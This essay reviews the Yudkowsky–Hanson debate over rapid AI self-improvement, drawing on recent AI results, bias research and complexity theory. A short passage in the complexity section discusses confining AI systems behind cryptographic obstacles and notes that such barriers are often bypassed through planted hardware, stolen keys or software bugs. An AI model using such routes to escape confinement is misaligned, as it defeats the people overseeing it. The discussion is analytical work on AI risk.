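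One commenter replied to Hanson that the result must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since a simple design had replaced complicated ones. A commenter on the other side compared updating on the result to updating on a terrorist attack. After a big attack, it is reasonable to become slightly more confident that attacks are getting worse, but each day without an attack should slightly reduce that confidence, and over a few years these changes may cancel out. People tend to argue about AI on the day of a breakthrough, when the evidence looks most one-sided.

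Both comments are right. If someone gives the two views equal odds and thinks AlphaGo Zero's success was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, that success should move them to odds of 2 to 1 in his favour. They should also count the years without such a result as evidence. If Hanson made a mistake, it was treating a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 as exactly 1.

### What would have changed their minds

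Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would move strongly the other way if there were a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and much the same throughout, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. He counted AlphaGo Zero as one data point in such a record. Someone else thought it was more like the third or fourth, since similar neural networks had already done well at recognising images and playing Atari games.

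Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. Yudkowsky thinks there must be some, because people are so much more capable than chimpanzees. But a commenter on his post cited a book in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most tests of intelligence and clearly better only at learning from others. This fits Hanson's view that people surpassed other primates mainly by accumulating culture.

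People on Yudkowsky's side argued that evolution can't have given us separate modules for chemistry and computer science, because our ancestors did neither. The commenter who leaned towards Hanson replied that a toolbox has no special tools for building wardrobes or chests of drawers, but a person can build both with a hammer, a saw and a screwdriver. A brain could likewise handle chemistry with many specialised parts that evolved for other purposes. So people's ability to learn almost any subject doesn't show how many parts their intelligence has.

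The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected AlphaGo Zero's method to work on chess with almost no changes, while another commenter expected conventional chess programs to remain stronger. In December 2017, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported that a new program, AlphaZero, had learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules and beaten Stockfish, a leading chess program. The sceptical commenter estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power and thought Stockfish might have done as well with the same amount. In 2020, however, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to it.

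In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on problems such as protein folding, a harder test than Go. AlphaFold later applied deep learning to protein folding, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it needed human data, in the form of protein structures determined in laboratories.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Around 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Both used a simple, standard design called a transformer. With enough computing power, a transformer could beat many specialised programs without further training for each task, and GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 largely because it was bigger. These models were a better test of Hanson's view than Go was, because language models can do many kinds of task.

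Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had got far ahead of the others, since GPT-3 didn't beat the best specialised programs on many tasks. A year later he estimated that the project had been a year or two ahead of its rivals, which is a long lead for a product but much shorter than a foom would give.

Language models also counted against some of what Hanson had said in 2008. He admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer one fact at a time, and expected AI to use Cyc's database well before it could use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Today's models learn from ordinary writing without Cyc. People still dispute whether these models have human-level intelligence, but the approach has gone much further than "fantasy" suggests.

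But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, finds that Hanson was right about computing power. Yudkowsky had thought that with the right program, a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson expected future AI to get its abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". That describes language models fairly well, although he imagined people entering much of the content by hand.

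### Hanson's test applied to the systems of 2025 and 2026

Some AI systems are now broad enough for Hanson's test, and their core method is still simple as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Most leading models with public designs use some form of transformer, and a good programmer can write a small working version in a few hundred lines. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the architecture of the system behind its recent proofs, so outsiders can't fully apply the test to it. Still, a single network can write software, translate and do mathematics, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a collection of separate tools.

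Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start from an enormous amount of human-produced material. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to applying AlphaGo Zero's approach to reasoning. It trained a model, R1-Zero, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The model became much better at mathematics, but it started from a network that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added examples of clear reasoning when training the released version.

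In 2017, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post had given a reason to expect this. In Go, everything a player needs is on the board, whereas someone who has never been to China can learn facts about it only from what other people say or write. Yudkowsky could reply that text is only a starting point, and that machines are now proving theorems nobody had proved before. That is a fair reply for mathematics, but most other fields have nothing like Lean to check a machine's results once it has learned what it can from human text.

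The practice environments Patel described are harder to assign to one side. Building them one at a time adds abilities piece by piece, as Hanson would expect, but all the practice goes into the same network, so it doesn't necessarily add parts to the system. The environments are therefore only slight evidence for Hanson's view on how many components a general intelligence has. They are stronger evidence for his view on how quickly one system could become good at everything, because someone has to build each environment first.

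The software around a model also contributes to its results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, with its teams of agents, proof checker and human go-betweens, resembled an organisation more than a single mind. However, the agents were copies of a model rather than thousands of different specialists, and in the Erdős benchmark a model settled two conjectures without human help.

Hanson also seems to have been right so far that no single team would be far ahead of the others. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its models on it. In 2026, Anthropic announced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than three months after OpenAI announced its proof on Navier–Stokes. Neither company has yet shown what would happen if an AI could redesign itself without people, which was the main point of the original debate.

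How complex these systems are depends on whether their training data counts. In 2017 one commenter suggested measuring complexity by the size of the program, but added that the training data "can't count for nothing". Otherwise, someone could call any complicated program simple by labelling most of it as data. AlphaGo Zero is simple even if its data counts, because it generated all of its games from a short list of rules. A language model also has a short program, but it looks very complex if its data counts, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text that no short program could have generated.

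The speed of progress depends on how much of that text a future system would need. People become generally intelligent after hearing and reading far fewer words than a language model is trained on. If a model could match today's best models after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, accumulated human knowledge would look much less like the barrier that Hanson described.

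## Human rules of thumb: defects, or what makes thinking feasible

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of human intelligence long before AlphaGo Zero. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass people. He wrote that some of his confidence in this came from research on heuristics and biases, which suggested to him that the human mind is very far from an optimal design.

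Critics of AI-risk thinkers see a longer argument behind remarks like this. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People make systematic errors, even on simple problems.
2. Simple statistical formulas predict better than experts do.
3. So human thinking is far from the best possible.
4. So machines can surpass it at everything.

The conclusion could be true even if this is a bad argument for it. It is hard to find anyone who has published the whole argument, so it matters who has claimed which part.

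### The Linda problem

The best-known example of a systematic error comes from a paper Kahneman and Tversky published in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

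Between 85 and 90 per cent of undergraduates at major universities chose the second answer, according to Mind Matters' *Humans Aren’t That Biased — and Machines Aren’t That Smart*. That answer can't be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If Linda has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller, and an 80 per cent chance of being a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance that she is both is 4 per cent. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so that answer feels more probable.

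Erik Larson, who wrote the Mind Matters article, also wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, a think tank committed to the idea that human beings are exceptional. In a Mind Matters sequel, *The Linda Problem Revisited, As If Reality Matters*, he argues that the students took the description as a story. In conversation, people assume a speaker mentions something because it is relevant, so they expect Linda's politics to affect the answer. He also cites the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say the students were answering a question about likelihood, which in everyday speech isn't the same as mathematical probability.

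Kay and King's point depends on the exact wording, and *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) quotes the question with the word "probable" in it. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, also defends the students, but he thinks "probable" is ambiguous. When people use it about a single person, they may mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by asking how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. With this wording, the fallacy largely disappears.

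The same change helps with a more practical problem. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes out positive for everyone who has it and for 5 per cent of those who don't. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill? Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by Samuels, Stich and Bishop, reports that only 18 per cent of a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School gave an answer close to this, while 45 per cent of the group said 95 per cent. In a later experiment that gave the numbers as counts of people, 76 per cent of participants got it right.

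Training also works. Gigerenzer (2018) reports in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to turn percentages into counts, 87 per cent could.

These experiments show that people can reason well about probability but often do badly when the numbers come in an unhelpful form. Samuels and colleagues think both camps accept this when they are being careful. Gigerenzer doesn't think that settles the matter, because the camps still disagree about what good reasoning is. For a comparison with machines, though, it hardly matters whether the doctors were irrational or just confused by percentages, because a program that applies Bayes' rule gives the right answer in either format and an untrained doctor often doesn't.

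It is less clear how much harm such errors do. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money for ever by paying a little for each swap and always ending up where they started. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched more than 100 studies of people with such inconsistent preferences and found none showing that anyone could exploit them this way. Gigerenzer admits that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is none. But if the errors are mostly harmless, a machine would gain little by avoiding them.

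### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things like whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. An expert could consider the whole case, or a clerk could put a few facts into a formula. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only a few of the studies.

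This looks like strong evidence against human judgement, but it is odd evidence against rules of thumb. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes showed that a formula could predict better than experts even if it gave every fact the same weight. Such a formula is itself a heuristic, because it adds up a handful of facts about the patient and ignores nearly everything else, while the experts were trying to take everything into account.

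The formulas also use only the facts that somebody has chosen to put into them. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this will predict better than the formula, however good its record. A formula that predicts reoffending more accurately than a parole officer is a narrow success, and nobody would expect it to do the rest of the officer's job.

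Formulas do not always beat human judgment. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether more than a million defendants would reoffend. According to Gigerenzer, nearly two decades passed before a study found that it predicted no better than ordinary people with no experience of the subject.

### Who has claimed what

Yudkowsky clearly makes the claim about systematic errors, and he infers from it that there is a lot of room for improvement above the human level. He describes this as an impression from knowing the field for a long time, not a conclusion from Linda or any other single experiment. One of his examples is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would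 break the rule, but most people fail to pick the 7. Yudkowsky finds this striking in a brain with 10¹⁴ processing elements.

People's impression of a field depends on which parts of it they read. Gigerenzer points to a 1967 review of 110 studies, which concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. By 2020 other papers had cited it 479 times, and had cited Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 article, which reached the opposite conclusion, more than 15,000 times. Some of this difference may be deserved, because the later article also proposed an influential theory. But it still creates a selection effect, because someone who read widely in the field would encounter negative findings about human judgement far more often than positive ones.

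Yudkowsky does not conclude from human errors at one task alone that machines would be superior at all tasks. People are terrible at multiplying large numbers, but he says this clearly doesn't limit how efficient they are at other problems. His example is Kasparov, who could compete with Deep Blue while considering perhaps two moves a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky's figure is two billion). He calls Kasparov's efficiency "amazing" and attributes it to his ability to use much of his brain for recognising patterns and planning.

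This is close to what defenders of heuristics say. Kasparov could ignore almost every legal move because he knew from experience which ones were worth considering. Yudkowsky adds that a later chess program, Rybka, was far stronger than Kasparov and needed less computing power than Deep Blue. It achieved this largely through better rules for choosing which moves to examine and for judging the resulting positions. So chess programs overtook people while also relying on rules of thumb.

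Bostrom's best-known remark on the subject, from a passage in *Superintelligence* reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, is that humanity is probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues from evolution rather than bias research. If intelligence increases slowly over evolutionary time, the first species to start a civilisation will probably be only just clever enough to do it, and we were the first. This is a reason to think that people are near the minimum intelligence for building a civilisation, but it doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go.

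### Puzzles and mysteries

Larson accuses AI enthusiasts of using "natural stupidity" to make machine intelligence look easy. If people are slow and hopelessly biased, matching them doesn't sound very hard. He aims the accusation at believers in a coming singularity or superintelligence, without quoting any of them.

The charge would be fair against anyone who reasoned that people must be simple to imitate because they fail the Linda problem. The undergraduates who failed it could also hold a conversation, cross a busy road and notice that a friend was upset, and research on bias doesn't measure how much machinery those abilities take. To match people, a machine has to do what they actually do, so a low opinion of them doesn't make the task easier and might lead someone to underestimate it.

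Larson also takes a more ambitious argument from Kay and King's *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). A puzzle has known rules and a definite solution, and more information brings the solution closer. In a mystery, people first have to work out what is going on, and more data may not help. The rules of probability suit a poker player, who knows every card in the pack. They are much less useful for questions such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, John Maynard Keynes's examples of real uncertainty. Leonard Savage, who worked out the modern theory of rational choice under uncertainty, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, where the person choosing knows every possible outcome in advance.

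Larson concludes that mysteries can't be turned into puzzles, so machines, which can only solve puzzles, are at an extreme disadvantage in the real world. But people don't turn mysteries into puzzles either. They get by with experience and rules of thumb, and he gives no reason why a machine couldn't do the same, except that nobody knows how to build one that reasons from clues to the most plausible explanation. Researchers trained language models largely to predict the next word of a text, a task very like a puzzle, yet the models can suggest explanations for a strange noise in a car or a sudden drop in sales. Larson regards this as a simulation made of words. Even if he is right, his argument gives us no reason to expect a machine to make useful suggestions about a mystery.

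Driverless cars are now on public roads, so his main example from the physical world no longer holds. In 2025 he wrote that self-driving cars had been stuck since about 2016 because words and data aren't enough for driving.

The distinction between puzzles and mysteries is still useful without the claim that machines can't solve mysteries. A mystery usually lacks the easy, reliable check on answers that Wei's verifier's law requires. So it is reasonable to expect AI to progress more slowly on mysteries and to treat a mathematical proof as weak evidence about them, but not to conclude that progress will never come.

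### When it pays to ignore information

Gigerenzer's case is stronger than Larson's because he tests particular rules. Following Herbert Simon, he argues that a heuristic can only be judged relative to the environment where people use it, an approach he calls *ecological rationality*.

Take-the-best is one of his rules. Suppose someone wants to guess which of two cities is larger. She checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each has a team in the top football division. If only one does, she picks that city and stops, without adding up the evidence from other clues. If the clue doesn't separate them, she goes on to the next one.

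In some environments, no weighted sum of the clues can beat deciding on the first clue that favours one city. If four clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the first favours one city while the rest favour its rival, the first still wins by 8 to 7. If the first clue favours neither city, the second decides in the same way, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. When the weights fall this steeply, looking at the remaining clues can never change the answer. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the other clues can outweigh the first by 8 to 4, so stopping early may be a mistake.

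Ignoring information can even make a prediction more accurate, and statisticians can explain when. Imagine a shopkeeper who uses past weeks to work out a rule for predicting sales. A different selection of weeks would have given her a slightly different rule. The *bias* of her method, in the statistical sense, is how far off its predictions are on average across all the selections she might have had. The *variance* measures how much the predictions change from one selection to another. Leaving aside random events that no method could predict,

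average squared error = bias² + variance

A crude rule, such as expecting the same sales as last year, leaves out a lot and so has a large bias, but it hardly changes with the selection of weeks. A flexible rule that takes account of weather, holidays and prices can have no bias at all, but with few weeks to learn from, it will pick up coincidences. Suppose that with 20 past cases the crude rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, while the flexible rule has 0 and 9. If the bias stays the same and the variance falls in proportion as the number of cases grows, the errors are:

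| Past cases | Crude rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 40 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| 200 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a point Gigerenzer gets right. With 20 cases, the crude rule is systematically wrong but still the better choice. A psychologist who listed its errors and persuaded the shopkeeper to switch to the unbiased rule would nearly double the shopkeeper's average squared error. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the flexible rule needs more data, not more computing power.

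With more than 40 cases, the crude rule does worse than the flexible one, and by 200 it loses by a wide margin. This favours those who expect machines to surpass people, because a machine can often learn from far more cases than a person will meet in a lifetime. A program can also use the crude rule for the first 40 cases and the flexible one afterwards. Even if a human rule of thumb is sensible, machines may still be able to match it. A computer can run take-the-best, for example, and Gigerenzer's group tests the rule that way.

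More data helps only if the old cases are still relevant. If customers' habits change so fast that anything older than 20 weeks is misleading, neither the shopkeeper nor a machine will ever have 200 useful cases. Gigerenzer therefore recommends simple rules for business and finance. His group worked with economists at the Bank of England on short decision trees for predicting which banks would fail, after finding that simple methods did better than complex ones when data were limited and extreme losses were relatively common. His group has also found data sets on which simple heuristics predicted at least as well as two standard machine-learning methods, random forests and support vector machines. This is a useful discovery, but it doesn't show how common such data sets are.

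### Errors as the price of thinking quickly

Other psychologists defend human judgement on the grounds that thinking takes time and computing power. In what they call *resource-rational analysis*, Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and others work out how a mind should use limited amounts of both, then check whether people make the errors such a mind would make.

One error they have studied is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their starting number. Suppose someone's starting guess is 16 too low, and each second of thought halves the error. Each unit of error costs her a penny, and each second costs 3 pence. The first second reduces the error from 16 to 8 and saves 8 pence, and the next saves 4. Another would save only 2 pence, less than it costs, so she should stop with an error of 4. If she does this every time, her answers will be biased towards her starting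 guesses, but she would be worse off if she thought for longer.

If a second of thought instead costs 0.3 pence, she should continue for five seconds and stop with an error of only 0.5. On this account, biases aren't signs of stupidity, but a mind that needs fewer resources for each computation should still have smaller ones. Someone who accepts this analysis can reject insults to human reasoning and still agree with Yudkowsky that it could be improved.

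Gigerenzer is also wary of this approach because finding the best moment to stop requires knowing the benefits and drawbacks of further thought, and in an open situation people often don't know either. He complains that economists redefined Simon's term "bounded rationality" as finding the best solution under constraints, when Simon wanted to know how people manage when no best solution can be found. Even chess, with its fixed rules, has too many possibilities for anyone to calculate the best move in most positions. If machines can't reason perfectly either, they will also need shortcuts, though perhaps different ones from ours.

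### The case for room above humans

Yudkowsky says his argument would still hold without what he calls "the embarrassing news from experimental psychology". Most of the argument is about how people evolved and what brains are made of.

Evolution improves brains through random changes and selection, and can't plan ahead or redesign anything from scratch. Yet the fossil record gives no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky infers that improving brains was not getting rapidly harder as they approached the human level, and he knows of no reason it should suddenly become harder just above that level. He also finds it remarkable that people can play chess or write software at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and for outwitting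 one another.

This is reasonable evidence that human intelligence isn't the maximum, but it comes from a single line of descent and includes nothing more intelligent than a person. There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky acknowledges. Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to ask how hard that was, so the record may make the process look easier than it usually is.

The evidence from brain size is mixed. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, which could have stopped brains from growing regardless of the benefits of thought. But some people have unusually large heads and did not harm their mothers at birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so Yudkowsky concludes that there was probably no strong recent pressure for larger brains. That might suggest diminishing returns, but natural selection favors intelligence only when it leads to more descendants.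 The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was far more productive than an ordinary scientist, with a brain that didn't look much bigger than anyone else's, but he had only one child.

Hardware is easier to compare. A brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, while a computer chip can perform billions. The brain makes up for much of this by doing a huge number of things at once, so a chip isn't tens of millions of times better at thinking. But a machine can also have more hardware, run all night and copy what it has learned. In an essay for Edge, an online science magazine, Bostrom makes the general point that human brain power is not a constant of nature like the speed of light.

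People are particularly bad at sharing what they know. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human minds combine poorly. A player with a good idea had to explain it in words, whereas a program could have copied the skill directly to all the others. He later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, which weakened the evidence substantially.

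None of this depends on the Linda problem, and ecological rationality doesn't answer most of it. A rule of thumb can suit its environment perfectly and still run on slow neurons in a person who needs eight hours' sleep and twenty years' education. Many people outside the LessWrong community also accept that machines could in principle surpass us. For example, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* states that no discernible principle prevents an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive.

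But the argument mostly concerns what is possible, while the critics complained about difficulty. Intelligence far beyond ours could be possible, and researchers could still take a century to find the rules that would let a machine reach it. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution does address difficulty, but what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. He lists the relation between these two kinds of difficulty as a separate question, and treats them as almost certainly different.

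### Machines with human biases

Neither side gave a very good description of the kind of machine that arrived. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published an experiment that gave the Linda problem to OpenAI's GPT-3, which chose the feminist bank teller, as most students do. GPT-3 was much broader than earlier systems but still biased, presumably because it learned from text by people with the same habits of thought. At least some machines got their breadth by absorbing human rules of thumb along with everything else.

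Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found in the same year that OpenAI's models at first fell for trick questions more often as they grew larger, giving the wrong answer that tempts people, but that the models behind ChatGPT mostly avoided these mistakes. So human-like biases are not a permanent feature of language models, at least on short questions of this kind. A newer model's success on the original Linda problem is weak evidence of this, because the problem, like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, has been in print too long to be a fair test. Hagendorff's group wrote new versions of its trick questions for this reason.

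These results count against the idea that a general intelligence must reason without heuristics. But they are compatible with Yudkowsky's view that a mind could be much better than ours, because a machine that shares some of our biases may still be faster, know more and make fewer mistakes overall.

### Does studying bias change what people think about AI?

Critics charge, in part, that AI-risk thinkers underrate how hard intelligence is because they have spent so long reading about human error. No published study seems to have tested this. A survey of LessWrong readers couldn't settle it, since the essays that taught many of them about bias also argued that AI was dangerous. It would be better to randomly assign some students to a course on heuristics and biases that doesn't mention AI, then compare their estimates of the difficulty of AI with those of other students.

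People who have written about the flaws in human thinking hold different views about AI. Kahneman told an interviewer in 2021 that AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence. Marcus wrote *Kluge* (2008), a book about how clumsily evolution put the human mind together, and became one of the best-known sceptics about current AI. Hanson founded the blog Overcoming Bias and doubts there will be a foom. Yudkowsky already expected machines to surpass people when he co-founded his institute in 2000, six years before he began writing for Hanson's blog.

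AI-risk thinkers have also used this research to correct probability estimates, a use the charge leaves out. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways, and argues that rapid self-improvement by AI is such an outcome. If seven independent routes to it each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, which is higher than most people would guess.

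A sceptic can use the same research in reply. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people overestimate the probability of outcomes that need many things to go right. If a catastrophe requires seven independent conditions and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. And if people judge a description of Linda more probable when it includes an extra detail, they may do the same with a detailed story about an AI taking over the world. Yudkowsky himself warns that concrete scenarios bring in many additional assumptions. So how knowing about these biases affects someone's view of AI depends on whether they think of the outcome as having many routes or many requirements.

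The best direct evidence for the charge is still Yudkowsky's statement that bias research gave him some of his confidence, though he also says he would have reached the same conclusion without it. Critics may doubt that he can know this, since people are often wrong about the causes of their own beliefs. But some of the most famous evidence that people make this mistake comes from the psychologists whom Gigerenzer accuses of exaggerating human irrationality.

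## Whether complexity theory puts general intelligence out of reach

Some problems may be too hard for any mind, even one far more intelligent than a human. Several critics use the theory of computation to argue that AI-risk thinkers expect machines to do the impossible. Some say a superintelligence would get stuck on the same hard problems as people, while others say nobody could build a generally intelligent machine in a feasible time.

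### Hard problems and powerful minds

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), Keith Adams objects that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do. Complexity theory does define hard problems precisely, and its results cover every possible method of solving them, including those only a superintelligence would think of. According to Adams, people who discuss AI risk usually grant the machine godlike powers of calculation and ask only how it would get control of the physical world. He thinks it would face hard problems everywhere, as we do.

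One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, the NP-hard task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For n cities there are (n − 1)! ÷ 2 different trips, because the starting city and direction don't matter. That makes 181,440 trips for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. A computer that measured a billion trips a second would need about two years for 20 cities and 140 trillion years for 30.

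Nobody has to measure every trip, though. A method from the 1960s needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, which would take the same computer less than a second for 20 cities, but more than 100,000 years for 60. On real maps, modern programs do far better. If a program can prove that every trip using a certain road is longer than one it has already found, it can discard all those trips without measuring them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a trip through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that would add less than 5 kilometres. If P and NP differ, no program can quickly find the exact answer for every possible list of cities, but delivery companies don't need such a program.

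Gwern wrote before Adams, in response to similar arguments by the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. As Gwern reconstructs their reasoning, intelligent agents mostly face hard problems and can solve only small cases of them. A more intelligent agent could therefore solve only slightly larger cases and gain only slightly more. Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument.

Complexity theory leaves out how fast a particular computer runs, so two minds can face the same theoretical limits and still differ enormously in practice. How much speed helps depends on the problem. If a method takes n² steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times larger in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can only add about 20 to n, because 2²⁰ is about a million. So Adams is right that speed alone helps little when a problem requires exponential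 time.

A mind can also gain a lot by being better than its rivals at a problem that none of them can solve perfectly. In 2016 the best chess program was probably Komodo, with a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. Neither could play perfectly. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game against Carlsen. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time if there were no draws. A gap of 476 points isn't small, but Gwern also gives examples with smaller gaps. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage, because its profits are only a few per cent of its revenue.

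Naam used complexity to argue against rapid self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The 70 per cent seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and so produce an AI just as intelligent. This answers Naam's example but not his general point, that each improvement may be harder than the last. Gwern accepts that returns may diminish, but says the important question is whether they run out near the human level or far above it.

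The same kind of argument exists for mathematics. One premise of *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) is that computability and complexity theory accurately measure how hard it is to discover proofs. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement of ordinary logic, whether it has a proof. Even deciding whether a statement has a proof up to a certain length is NP-hard. These results apply to past mathematicians as much as to OpenAI's agents, but neither group has had to settle every statement. Both work on particular statements, and often fail. Machines will probably always fail to prove some theorems, but the general decision problem is a poor measure of how hard it is to prove the theorems mathematicians care about.

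Cryptography is Adams's best case, because cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in almost every instance. He suggests confining AI systems in the same way, with obstacles they could overcome only by solving a hard problem. Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency often got into secure systems without solving any such problem, as Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. It planted hardware in computers on their way to customers, stole keys, and exploited software bugs.

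Adams also asks people who want extreme measures against AI to base their case on something as rigorous as complexity theory. This is a fair complaint about vague talk of godlike machines, but his own reassurance needs similar support. He would have to identify something a machine must do to cause a catastrophe and show that it is hard in the cases the machine would meet. He hasn't done this, and he admits that he has no exact way to turn results about cryptography into results about AI safety. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, thinks robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems.

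### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that training a machine on data cannot produce human-like intelligence in a feasible time. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that finding the right computation is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs a program that fits in her computer's memory and meets this condition:

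probability of human-like behaviour ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The number of bits needed to describe a situation is n. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Suppose 2 out of 10 behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². Random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 20.01 per cent of the time would be good enough. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time she runs it.

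The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. The input is a set of examples that each pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no program of that length can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which is true.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If she tried many times and never did better than chance, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. Her method would solve Hirahara's problem quickly. On standard assumptions in complexity theory, the problem can't be solved quickly, so she has no such method.

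Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They say the same of programs meant to reproduce a single broad ability, such as language or perception. They also think engineers could not build the parts separately, because a fast way to make and join the parts would also be a fast way to make the whole.

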